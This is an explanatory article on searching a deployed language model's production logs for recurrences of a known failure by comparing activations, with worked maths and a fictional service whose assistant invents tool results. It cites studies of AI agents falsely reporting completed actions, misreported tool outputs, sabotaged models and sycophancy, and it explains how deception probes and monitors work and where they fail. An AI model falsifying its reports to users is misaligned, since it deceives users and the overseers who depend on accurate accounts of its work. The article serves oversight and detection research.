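# Searching production logs for activations that resemble a known AI failure

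## What the search is for and the ideas it rests on

Activation search is a method for finding further cases of a known failure in the logs of a deployed language model. The company that runs the model starts from a conversation in which people have confirmed that the model misbehaved. It takes the activations (the numbers the model computed internally) from that conversation, searches the logs for conversations with similar activations, and passes the closest matches to a reviewer. The more familiar alternative is a text classifier, which here means any detector that reads what the user and the model wrote, from a keyword list to a second language model. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tested activation search in this form on a provider's production logs, so the evidence for it is mostly indirect.

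After confirming a failure, the provider needs to know how often it has happened, which users it affected, whether someone needs to tell them, and whether it has stopped if engineers have since changed something. In 2026 Anthropic had to answer questions like these after Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that contained a fourth incident, and the company later widened the search to roughly 481 million.

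A random sample may be enough if the provider only wants to know how often a failure occurs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from two weeks of March 2026 and had a language model with fixed instructions grade each one for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour. Because the instructions are fixed, the same measurement can be repeated later to see whether a rate has changed. However, a sample can't be used to identify affected users outside it, and it is poorly suited to detecting rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

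A drop in the number of cases found is evidence that a fix worked only if the search catches the same share of cases before and after the fix. OpenAI built tests from failures it had observed in long-running models, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is a good reason to turn incidents into tests, but tests don't replace searching the logs again, where the failure may take forms that the test writers did not think of.

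Searching logs after an incident differs from blocking misuse in real time. A blocking monitor has to produce a result before the model's next action takes effect, and each false alarm interrupts somebody. A log search starts after the harm has happened, but it can take hours, use what came after the failure as well as what came before, and leave doubtful cases to a person.

The search also differs from looking for failures that nobody has seen yet. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which describes an automated way of probing models for weaknesses, separates a failure case (one input on which the model goes wrong) from a failure mode (a recurring pattern of cases with a common error mechanism). Someone investigating an incident already has a failure case and suspects that it belongs to a failure mode. They may be wrong, since some incidents are probably one-offs.

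Internal activity may be more useful for finding further examples of a known kind of failure than for finding new kinds. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) fitted a score to the internal states of a Qwen model on known failures, all caused by small changes to the input. The frozen score then guided a search through new rewordings of 241 exam questions that the model had answered correctly. The score did favour rewordings that made the model fail, but the search found no new reusable family of failures. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment covered one model and one rather artificial kind of failure.

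### An invented service and its failure

Suppose a provider runs an assistant that handles 10 million conversations a day, each 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of a word). The assistant can call tools, such as a search engine or a company database, but it sometimes reports a tool result it never received. For example, a customer asks when a parcel will arrive, the call to the shipping database times out, and the assistant replies that the database shows delivery on Thursday. This kind of failure happens in 100 conversations a day, and each one after the documented conversation is called a recurrence.

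The service is fictional, but similar failures have been measured in real models. One of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked, "Lying About Tools", covers misstating what a tool returned and inventing tool results. Its rate was 206.8 per 100,000 assistant turns for GPT-5.4, up from 65.0 for GPT-5.2. The fictional failure is far rarer, at one conversation per 100,000, which is reasonable for a narrower fault but makes the search harder. The rarest of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in which the model remarks in its reasoning that it is being evaluated, occurred at a rate of 2.2 per 100,000 turns. These comparisons are rough because the measured rates count turns and the fictional one counts conversations. If the fictional provider graded a random 700,000 of one day's conversations, it should expect to catch seven of that day's 100 failures.

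### Activations and how to compare them

A language model turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads the vector at a token along with the vectors at earlier tokens, computes an update, and adds it to what was there:

new vector = old vector + the layer's update

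This running vector is the residual stream. An activation here means the vector at one token and one layer, usually recorded from the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from this vector after the final layer, so any information it has computed that affects the prediction must be added to the vector by then. In the invented service, each activation has 8,192 numbers, so one conversation produces about 16.4 million numbers at a single layer.

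The usual way to compare two activations is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction. Multiply the matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products of matching entries add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. Length doesn't affect the similarity, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) score 1. The arithmetic is the same for vectors with 8,192 entries.

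Nearest-neighbour search finds the stored vectors closest to a given vector under a chosen similarity measure. In activation search, the given vectors are activations from confirmed examples of the failure, which form the query set. The search ranks logged conversations by how close their activations are to the query set.

### Why the same failure might look alike inside

Suppose the invented failure recurs twice, once in English about a parcel and once in German about a blood test. The two cases share hardly a word, but in both the model writes as though a tool had answered when none has. If the model represents that mismatch at all, it should do so in the activations around the false report. The direction may also be similar both times, which activation search depends on.

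There is decent evidence that resemblance between texts is a poor guide here. In *OBLIQ-Bench*, Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026) searched 507,729 real English chat logs for 40 described types of failure. Keyword search put under 1% of the relevant conversations in its top 100. The best single-step retriever used a text embedding, a vector that a separate model makes from the text alone, and put 23% of them in its top 100. But when the language model GPT-5.2 ranked a pool of the relevant conversations mixed with several hundred others, 83% of the relevant ones reached the top 100. This suggests that a capable model can mostly recognise these failures in the text, and that the difficulty is in finding the right conversations to give it.

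Two features of the study limit how far its result carries over. The researchers had the queries written to avoid the wording of the logs, which deliberately made word matching hard, and they searched from a description of a failure, whereas an incident would supply a transcript. Their result shows that there is a gap to fill, but they did not test whether activations can fill it.

The closest documented case involving activations is in Anthropic's system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers gave the model a tool that returned 492 for a maths problem whose answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. The researchers examined its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands, most of which people can label in words. Features for deception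 and mistakes were active on the tokens just after the false number, so in this case the model's internal state reflected the false report, at least once it had made it.

The same case shows how easy it is to read too much into such features. The researchers first suspected an intent to deceive because of them, but then traced the computation and found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and was drawing on that earlier result. The case also differs from the invented failure because a tool result did arrive. A single example also can't show that a false report about a parcel and one about a blood test would end up near each other.

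### Earlier work on errors that lie close together

The idea predates chatbots, and much of it comes from research on image classifiers. *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020) reports that different types of erroneous input mostly occupied separate regions of a network's next-to-last layer. A linear classifier could tell the types apart from that layer's activations, but did little better than chance from the network's top confidence score alone.

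A year later d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, turned this kind of closeness into a search for errors. They took the vector *x* that a network computes for each input in its last hidden layer, and chose a centre *μ* and a precision *τ* that set how tightly a "spotlight" focuses. Each input gets the weight

weight = max(1 − *τ*|*x* − *μ*|², 0)

so an input at the centre counts fully and a distant one counts for nothing. An optimiser then moves and resizes the spotlight to make the weighted average error as large as possible, subject to a minimum total weight that stops it from settling on a handful of points. On a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews the first spotlight landed on reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently took to be negative. The reviews with the largest individual errors were much less informative, and nearly all of them simply carried the wrong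 label.

This scheme is awkward to apply to language models because they have a vector for every token and no obvious single vector for the whole text. In a shorter version of the paper, d'Eon, Wright and colleagues had this problem with a question-answering model. They joined all its token vectors into a single vector of about 300,000 numbers, then used random projection to reduce it to 1,000. Successive spotlights were then very similar, possibly because of the projection.

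*SEAL* (2022) also uses the final hidden layer, but clusters only the texts on which a classifier does worst, roughly the 2% with the highest error. *ESCAPE* (2023) still lists it as an open challenge that people can hardly recognise systematic errors among thousands of points in such a space. None of these tools starts from a known failure.

*Data-Centric Debugging*, by Singla, Chegini and colleagues, is the closest precedent for this method. The researchers started with 1,031 images that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had got wrong. They searched a pool drawn from about 950,000 web images for those with the most similar next-to-last-layer activations, then retrained the classifier with these matches added. Accuracy on 719 other failures, which they had kept out of the search, rose from 0% to 29.6%. Adding random images from the same classes instead raised it to 20.2%, so choosing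 similar images helped, but much of the gain came from just having more images of the right objects.

Two of their findings matter for conversation logs. First, an image's nearest neighbours shared its object far more often than its setting, so a search from a bird in snow would tend to return birds rather than snowy scenes. By analogy, a search from a false report about a parcel may return many honest conversations about parcels. An investigator therefore also needs matched counterexamples, which are conversations that resemble the failure in topic and form but don't contain it. Second, the best matches came from the activations of DINO, a separately trained network. The activations of ResNet-50, the kind of network that had made the mistakes, did worse. If that held for language too, a good text embedding might work better than the failing model's own activations.

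In a forum post, Ho proposed applying the idea to deployed language models by taking an input that a user has flagged and looking at its nearest neighbours. Ho suggests this could even reveal failures without keeping private data. A small accompanying test used yes/no questions about personality and opinions, and averaged each model's layer-0 activations over all the tokens. These averages predicted a model's answers to ordinary questions less well than off-the-shelf text embeddings did, but they did well on questions with a hostile prefix once similar prefixed questions had been stored. Layer 0 comes before most of the model's processing, and Ho leaves open whether later layers would pick up hallucination or deception.

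### Measuring a search

Suppose a log holds 1,000 conversations and the failure happened in 10 of them. A search flags 20 conversations, of which 8 are real recurrences.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all conversations with the failure | 10 of 1,000, or 1% |
| Recall | share of true recurrences that the search finds | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Precision | share of flagged conversations that are true recurrences | 8 of 20, or 40% |
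| False positive rate | share of harmless conversations that the search flags | 12 of 990, or about 1.2% |

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is 0.001% in the invented service. With the same recall and false positive rate, a search there would flag 80 of the day's 100 recurrences, along with about 121,000 harmless conversations.

### The steps of the job

The provider must first decide what data it may keep, who may read it, and whether a text classifier would be enough and cost less. It then collects confirmed examples of the failure and matched counterexamples, and chooses which tokens and layers to take the query set from. It also needs activations for the logged conversations, either from storage or by replay, which means running the stored text through the same model again. The provider ranks the conversations by how close their activations are to the query set and sets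 a threshold. Reviewers check the conversations above the threshold, and also check a sample from below it to estimate how much the search missed.

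## Turning a documented failure into a search query

### Deciding what counts as the same failure

Before it collects any activations, the provider needs a written definition of the failure that is clear enough for two reviewers reading the same transcript to usually agree on whether the failure occurred. A single incident can fit many definitions. The reply about the parcel can be described as a false statement, a badly handled timeout, or an invented delivery date, and each description would lead to a different set of examples.

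In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had to make this sort of distinction for agents, which are models that carry out tasks through many tool calls. They ran nine models on 477 simulated everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and had a language model compare what each agent told the user with the record of what it had done. A report counts as falsification if it makes an explicit claim that the record contradicts, as concealment if it omits something important that the agent already knew, and as equivocation if it is evasive about such a problem. Honestly reported failures don't count as any of these. In one falsification, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of queries, deleted nothing, and told the user that it had deleted all eligible email threads. Under the rules, output from code that ran at turn *t* can't show that the agent knew something before turn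 *t* + 1.

The invented failure is a narrow kind of falsification. A workable definition is that the assistant presents information as the result of a tool call when the log up to that point contains no such result. This includes cases where the assistant never called the tool. It excludes false reports of a result that did arrive, as in the Claude Opus 4.6 case, and guesses that the assistant labels as guesses.

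The definition doesn't mention intent, because reviewers can't see intent in a log. Some evidence also suggests that intent is a poor target for activation methods. According to *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Papernotes' summary of a study by Kirch and colleagues, probes (small classifiers trained on labelled activations) keep working in new settings when the behaviour is evident in the text, but probes for deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance are much more fragile.

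### Confirmed examples and matched counterexamples

The documented conversation is the first confirmed example. User complaints may supply a few more, and the provider can produce others by restarting the model just before the false reply and sampling about 50 new replies. Language models choose their words partly at random, so some of these replies will probably contain an invented result again and others will state that the call timed out. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, built their comparison sets this way at OpenAI, pairing a model's bad replies with its good replies to the same prompts. A reply that states the timeout is an unusually close counterexample because its conversation is identical to the documented one until the reply begins.

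Without counterexamples, a query can easily detect something other than the failure. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on activations to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, and accuracy on held-out requests from the same datasets was above 98%. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers recognised only 8% to 37% of the rewritten requests as harmless. When they paraphrased the harmless versions into a different form, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, so the classifiers had mostly learned how harmful requests tend to be phrased.

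The provider's counterexamples to the invented failure need to include both replies that admit a timeout and true reports of a result that arrived. If they all admit a timeout, the failures differ from them in stating a delivery date, so the search may return conversations in which the assistant states dates. If they are all true reports, only the failures contain a timeout, so the search may return conversations with timeouts.

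In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) had a similar problem with sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false claim. In 29% of their counterexamples, the user was right and the model agreed honestly. A probe that has only learned to spot agreement would wrongly label these cases sycophantic. But Bajwa and Poesio didn't measure their probes' performance on these cases alone, so some of their sycophancy scores may still come from spotting agreement.

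The provider can also keep the false reply word for word and change the context before it. If the provider inserts a database result giving Thursday, the same sentence about the parcel becomes true. Bajwa and Poesio built their training pairs for deception this way, placing the same fact after an instruction to be either an honest or a deceptive assistant. They measured the resulting probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The best probe reached 0.992 on another dataset where only the context differed, but none did better than 0.706 on role-play dialogues where the honest and deceptive answers had different words. A query set built entirely from edited contexts could fail in the same way, so it seems safer to mix them with other constructions.

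### Working with very few examples

A provider may have fewer than ten confirmed cases when it starts looking. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested probes under this constraint on two tasks. The first was to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The second was to recognise dishonest answers from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, using questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally but falsely under pressure. They compared training with equal numbers of positive and negative examples against training with all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

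| Task | Positive examples | Change in AUROC from using all negatives | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

These are averages over the five best probes. The extra negatives helped most when positives were scarce, at least by AUROC. The benefit did not clearly carry over when the researchers tried the email probes on spam text messages. With 1 to 10 positives, using all the negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031. Spam is also an easy concept for a modern model, as the researchers acknowledge, so the paper's title somewhat overstates its evidence.

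Still, many negatives are easy to collect. The invented failure occurs in one conversation per 100,000, so 2,000 random conversations should contain about 0.02 failures, and the provider can treat all 2,000 as negatives without reading them. They can't replace matched counterexamples, because very few will involve a failed tool call, but they do show what ordinary traffic looks like.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the positive set this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 for the five best probes, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples would. Across all 13 probe designs, tripling the set worked best. Expanding it to ten or twenty times its original size usually hurt performance, probably because the probes started to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.

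One of their designs is close to activation search. It scores a text by its cosine similarity to the average positive example minus its similarity to the average negative one. It performed much worse with many synthetic examples, and the researchers suggest that a batch of near-identical texts skews the average. For a search query, one synthetic example per real example seems like a sensible limit, and fresh replies from the deployed model are preferable.

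The variety of examples probably matters more than the number. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) examined how many examples a probe needs for three concepts. For each kind of conversation, 7 to 11 synthetic examples of that kind were typically enough for half the improvement that more data would eventually bring. How much training on one kind helped with the others depended on the concept. Probes for high-stakes situations, trained on real examples of one kind, scored a median AUROC of 0.87 on the other kinds. Probes for whether a reply followed the user's instruction, which can go wrong in quite different ways, scored 0.59, not far above guessing.

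Nobody knows which of these the invented failure resembles. If false reports about parcels and blood tests have little in common inside the model, 20 parcel examples will help less than five examples of each.

In 2024 Anthropic built a detector from a single pair of examples, the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. The detector was the difference between the activations at the two final tokens. It almost perfectly separated the coding questions that a sabotaged model would answer with insecure code from the ones it would answer safely. But the researchers had deliberately trained that fault into the model, and they left open whether the method would work on deception that arises naturally.

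### Choosing a layer

The next step is to choose which layer to read. The first layers mostly represent the individual words, and the last ones feed the prediction of the next word, so people usually start in the middle. Bajwa and Poesio tested all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that layer 12 was best for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations. They suggest that a more complex judgement takes more layers to form. The choice may not matter much for a simple distinction, since every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996 for deception on their training data.

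A query from a single layer misses anything the model represents clearly only at other layers. Using several layers would reduce this risk but multiply the data to store or recompute.

With only a few examples, a useless layer can look good by chance. Suppose the provider has five pairs of failures and counterexamples, and checks at each layer whether every failure is closer to the other failures than its paired counterexample is. A useless layer would pass all five checks about once in 32 tries, so two or three layers could pass in an 80-layer model even if all of them were useless. Unless one region of layers is clearly better, a middle layer is a reasonable default.

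### Choosing tokens and combining them

A conversation of 2,000 tokens has 2,000 activations at the chosen layer, and most are unrelated to the failure. A reviewer can mark the relevant tokens in the confirmed examples. Bajwa and Poesio kept only the tokens where the behaviour occurs, which were the reply for sycophancy and the whole description for high-stakes situations. They also removed formatting markers, which made up 53% of the tokens in their high-stakes training examples and diluted the signal.

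For the parcel case, the relevant tokens are the claim that the database shows delivery on Thursday and a few tokens after it. The later tokens matter because, in the Claude Opus 4.6 case, the features for deception and mistakes were active just after the false number. The query should exclude the timeout message itself, or it will match any timeout. The activations at the claim can still carry information about the timeout, because the model can attend to earlier tokens when it computes them.

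Nobody has marked the tokens in the logged conversations, so the search needs a rule that works without a reviewer. It also needs pooling, a way to combine many tokens into one vector or score. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the three common pooling methods. The fourth row of this table combines two of them.

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
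| Last token | The activation at the final token, which can draw on everything before it | Anything the model no longer needs by the end |
| Mean | The average over all tokens | Signals that occupy only a few tokens |
| Maximum | The largest value in each entry of the vector, over all tokens | Protection against outliers |
| Best window | The highest score among averages over short runs of tokens | Evidence spread across the conversation |

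"Maximum" can refer to two procedures. The one in the table takes the largest value of each vector entry across tokens, which can produce a vector that never occurred at any single token. The other scores every token and keeps the highest score. Zhang and colleagues did this with everything their agents wrote. This second procedure is better suited to searching for a short false claim because a reviewer can see which token produced the match.

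No single way of pooling across tokens works best in every case. In *Measuring Concept Content*, the last token worked best for environmental topics and the maximum for social and governance topics. Bajwa and Poesio got their best results for sycophancy from the last token, because their replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final words. For high-stakes situations, where the evidence is spread out, averaging over all tokens gave an AUROC of 0.774 on real conversations, compared with 0.687 for the last token.

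Averaging works very poorly in a long agent session. A false claim of 10 tokens makes up 0.5% of a 2,000-token conversation, but only 0.005% of a 200,000-token session. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using requests for help with cyberattacks hidden in very long prompts full of code. A simple probe that was trained on short prompts and averaged over all tokens missed 99% of these requests.

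Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens has the opposite problem. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, because a long text gives a detector many more chances to find something that looks suspicious. The researchers chose a probe that computes weighted averages over windows of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Their task was to classify user requests, so these figures may not transfer to false statements by an assistant, but the effect of length should still apply.

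Another option for agents is to average over the tokens in each step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tried to identify the step where an agent went wrong. On one benchmark with Qwen3.5-9B, its basic method found the right step 39% of the time when it averaged over the step's tokens and 29% when it used only the last token. The paper's explanation is that the last token mostly reflects what comes next.

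Length can also distort the comparison between an example and its counterexample. Suppose two texts of *L* tokens are identical except for the last token. A token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so all the others are the same in both texts and cancel when one average is subtracted from the other:

mean(*a*) − mean(*b*) = (*a*_L − *b*_L) / *L*

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirmed, on 5,030 items from a set of true and false statements, that averaging adds nothing except division by the example's length, *L*. This division gives longer examples less influence when many differences are combined. One simple probe called 66% of the claims true with the division and 55% without it. Fixed-length windows avoid this uneven weighting.

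The provider could also avoid pooling by asking the model a question. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) added a task-specific question to the text before reading the activations, which significantly improved accuracy on moderation, question answering and sentiment tasks. Here the question might be whether the assistant actually received the result it reports. The model would have to process every conversation again with the question attached, so the provider couldn't use activations stored when the conversation took place. The new activations would also reflect the model's later judgement of the conversation, which may differ from its state while it was writing.

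### Searching with features that have labels

A raw activation has no readable parts. If a query made from parcel conversations contains a strong component for parcels, nobody can find it by looking at the 8,192 numbers. The labelled features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) offer a way round this. The SAE computes them from the activation:

features = σ(*W* × activation + *b*)

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, and training sets the weights *W* and *b* so that a second set of weights can rebuild the original activation from the few active features. A reviewer could read the labels of the query's most active features and delete the ones about parcels and dates.

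In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used such features to search text. They passed each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and took its activations at layer 50. An SAE turned each activation into 65,536 features, about 61,500 of which had a label. Such labels come from showing a language model phrases that activate a feature and phrases that don't, and asking what the first group has in common. For each feature, they kept the highest value across the document's tokens, which gave each document a single list of feature values.

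A search starts from a plain-language description, such as "a reply that expresses empathy". The system finds features with labels similar to the description, and a language model can then discard the irrelevant ones and rank the rest. Each document's score is a weighted sum of the remaining features.

To test this, the researchers assembled six collections of 10,000 texts and wrote 30 to 50 queries for each. The queries described properties that a text can have without mentioning them, and a language model judged which texts were relevant. The rival methods were text embeddings from OpenAI, Google and Qwen, and keyword search with terms suggested by a language model. The strongest rival used a language model to write example phrases that might occur in a matching text, then searched for texts whose OpenAI embeddings were close to those of the phrases.

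The main score was mean average precision. It averages the precision of the ranking down to each relevant text, first over a query's relevant texts and then over all queries. If a query has two relevant texts, ranked first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and their average is 0.75.

| Collection | OpenAI embeddings with example phrases | SAE features | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
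| Chat prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chat responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile (mixed web text) | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

SAE features were clearly better than embeddings on three collections, clearly worse on chat prompts and about level on the other two. Combining the two rankings beat either method alone on every collection except reasoning traces. For chat responses, which are closest to an assistant's logs, an average of 7.6 of the top ten results were relevant with SAE features, 7.2 with embeddings and 8.4 with both. The researchers chose each method's settings by its average score on these same collections, so all the numbers may be slightly too high.

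One of the paper's examples shows why SAE features might help find failures. For a query about a model stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text that discussed models losing track of a conversation, while SAE features returned one that repeated the same few French words over and over. Someone looking for invented tool results has the same difficulty, since a text embedding may favour conversations in which users discuss tool errors.

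Jiang and colleagues also report that SAE features were two to eight times cheaper than a language model, but for describing how datasets differ, not in the search benchmark. SAE features take more compute than ordinary embeddings. Their software accepted at most 2,048 tokens, which is barely enough for a typical conversation in the invented service and too few for a long agent session. The method can also search only for things the SAE has learned to represent, and the SAE may have no feature for reporting a result that never arrived. *Investigating task-specific prompts* favoured raw activations over SAE features when compute was not a constraint.

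### A reader model and the model that failed

The reader model in that study did not write most of the texts it processed, so its activations represent the text. A deployed model's activations may also contain information it never wrote down, such as the answer that Claude Opus 4.6 had already worked out for itself. Activation search is most useful if this unwritten information distinguishes the failure.

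The transcript may be enough to find a false report. Zhang and colleagues ran transcripts of Gemini agent sessions through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. A probe on that model's activations separated falsified sessions from others with an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 57% of the 37 falsified sessions, and at 1% it caught only 19%. This worked because the transcript contained both the false claim and the evidence against it.

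The invented service's logs also contain both. In the image experiment by Singla and colleagues, a separate network found better matches than the one that had made the mistakes. Together, these are a reason to try a reader model alongside the deployed one. A reader can also process logs from several versions of the assistant, whereas a query taken from one version's activations may not work on the next.

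### Separating causes from side effects

A feature can be more active during a failure without contributing to it. When an assistant invents a delivery date, for example, a feature for reassuring customers might be active only because the assistant reassures people whenever it gives a date. Dupre la Tour and Mossing developed a way to look for the features that make a bad reply more likely.

The direct test is to set one feature to its average level and measure how much less likely the reply becomes. This takes a separate run for every feature, and their SAEs typically have about two million. They therefore estimate the effect from the gradient, which shows how a small change in the activation would affect the model's error in predicting the reply:

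attribution = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

In this formula, *a* is the activation at one token of the prompt, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, *d* is the feature's direction and *g* is the gradient. If a feature is 3 units above its average and each extra unit reduces the prediction error by 0.2, its attribution is 0.6. A feature at its average level has an attribution of zero, even if it could strongly affect the reply when active. The researchers average the attribution over the prompt, subtract the same average for a good reply to the same prompt, and then average the difference over many pairs.

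Researchers tested this method on two models. One had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They used 35 pairs of replies for the first and 148 for the second. For each model, they selected the 100 features with the highest attribution and, for comparison, the 100 whose activity differed most between that model and a separate, well-behaved one. They then strengthened or weakened each feature while a model was writing and had GPT-5 grade the results. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger than that of the comparison features.

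A feature that causes a failure can still be a poor search term. The same feature ranked first in both experiments. Strengthening it increased misaligned replies by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, but in ordinary text it responded most strongly to heated political writing. A search on that feature alone would mix two different failures with a lot of political argument.

Another problem with using the method for search is that it measures features on the prompt, which is identical for the good and the bad reply. A feature it selects is therefore just as active there when the model goes on to behave well. Searching prompts for such features would find conversations where the failure was likely, whether or not it happened. It seems better to use attribution to shorten the list of candidate features, then check which of them are also more active in the false replies than in the counterexamples.

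### A query for the invented failure

Suppose the invented model has 80 layers. The provider has found two more cases through complaints and has produced another seven by forcing calls to time out, so it has 10 confirmed examples. They cover the parcel database, blood-test records, a calendar and a search engine. A reasonable first specification would be:

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Failure | The assistant presents information as a tool result, and the log up to that point contains no such result |
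| Exclusions | False reports of results that did arrive, and guesses labelled as guesses |
| Confirmed examples | 10, from four different tools |
| Matched counterexamples | 30. Each example has a reply that admits the failed call, a true report of a result that arrived, and a copy of the false reply with a matching result inserted before it |
| Ordinary conversations | 2,000, drawn at random from the logs |
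| Activations | The deployed model's residual stream at layer 40, from the version that produced the logs |
| Tokens in the examples | A window of 10 tokens covering the false claim and what follows it |
| Tokens in the logs | Every window of 10 tokens that the assistant wrote |
| Pooling | The mean within each window, with the best-matching window representing the conversation |
| SAE features | A second query, using features more active in the false claims than in the counterexamples, minus any with labels about parcels, dates or other topics |

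Before searching 10 million conversations, the provider should test the query on a tool whose examples were not used to build it. It can build the query from the three tools other than the blood-test tool, then check whether the false reports about blood tests rank above their counterexamples. If they don't, the query probably captures something about parcels or calendars, and the provider should collect examples from more tools before searching.

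## Ranking logged conversations by similarity

The provider now has layer 40 activations for 10 confirmed failures, 30 matched counterexamples and 2,000 ordinary conversations. To rank logged conversations, it needs a rule that turns each conversation's activations into a single score. In the formulas below, *x* is the average activation over one 10-token window of the assistant's text, and a conversation's score is the score of its best window.

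### Similarity to one example or to an average

The simplest rule needs only one confirmed failure. It takes the cosine similarity between *x* and that failure's activation, *q*:

score(*x*) = cos(*x*, *q*)

The trouble is that topic can easily dominate this score. Suppose an activation had only three entries, which measured how much the conversation is about billing, whether the failure is present, and how much the conversation is about travel. (The entries of real activations don't have such neat meanings.) The query is (4, 1, 0), a failure in a conversation about a bill. The log contains a billing conversation without the failure, (4, 0, 0), and a travel conversation with it, (0, 1, 4). Their similarities to the query are:

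- billing, no failure: 16 / (√17 × 4) = 0.97
- travel, failure: 1 / (√17 × √17) = 0.06

The harmless conversation ranks first by a wide margin because billing accounts for 16 of the 17 units in the query's squared length and the failure for only one.

With several confirmed failures, the provider can use their average, *F*:

score(*x*) = cos(*x*, *F*)

Averaging keeps what the examples share and weakens what differs between them. If the query set also contains a travel failure, (0, 1, 4), the average is (2, 1, 2). A billing failure then scores 0.73, just above a harmless billing conversation at 0.67. But a harmless conversation about both topics, such as a refund for a flight, might be at (2, 0, 2) and would score 0.94, because the average still contains more billing and travel than failure.

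### Subtracting the counterexamples

A better rule uses the counterexamples to remove the topic. If *C* is their average, the direction from the counterexamples to the failures is

*v* = *F* − *C*

and the score is the projection of *x* onto it:

score(*x*) = *v* · *x*

A strict projection would also divide by the length of *v*, but that doesn't change the ranking. In the billing example, subtracting the matched counterexample, (4, 0, 0), from the query leaves (0, 1, 0), which contains only the failure.

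| Logged conversation | Activation | Cosine to the query | Projection after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing, no failure | (4, 0, 0) | 0.97 | 0 |
| Travel, failure | (0, 1, 4) | 0.06 | 1 |
| Travel, no failure | (0, 0, 4) | 0 | 0 |

The detector that Anthropic built in 2024 from one pair of yes and no answers used this kind of direction. The cosine probe that Tyagi and Heimersheim tested uses the same two averages differently:

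score(*x*) = cos(*x*, *F*) − cos(*x*, *C*)

In the example this gives −0.03 for the harmless billing conversation and 0.06 for the travel failure. The failure correctly ranks higher, but the gap is small because the topic still accounts for most of each activation's length. Tyagi and Heimersheim left tests of the plain projection to future work, so their results don't show which of the two rules is better in practice.

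Subtraction works only if the two groups cover the same topics in the same proportions. Suppose the provider averages three billing failures and one travel failure, then subtracts the average of one billing counterexample and one travel counterexample. The averages are (3, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 2), and the difference is (1, 1, −1). The harmless billing conversation now scores 4 and the travel failure −3, so topic again outweighs the failure in the ranking. The specification for the invented failure avoids this by giving every failure its own three counterexamples.

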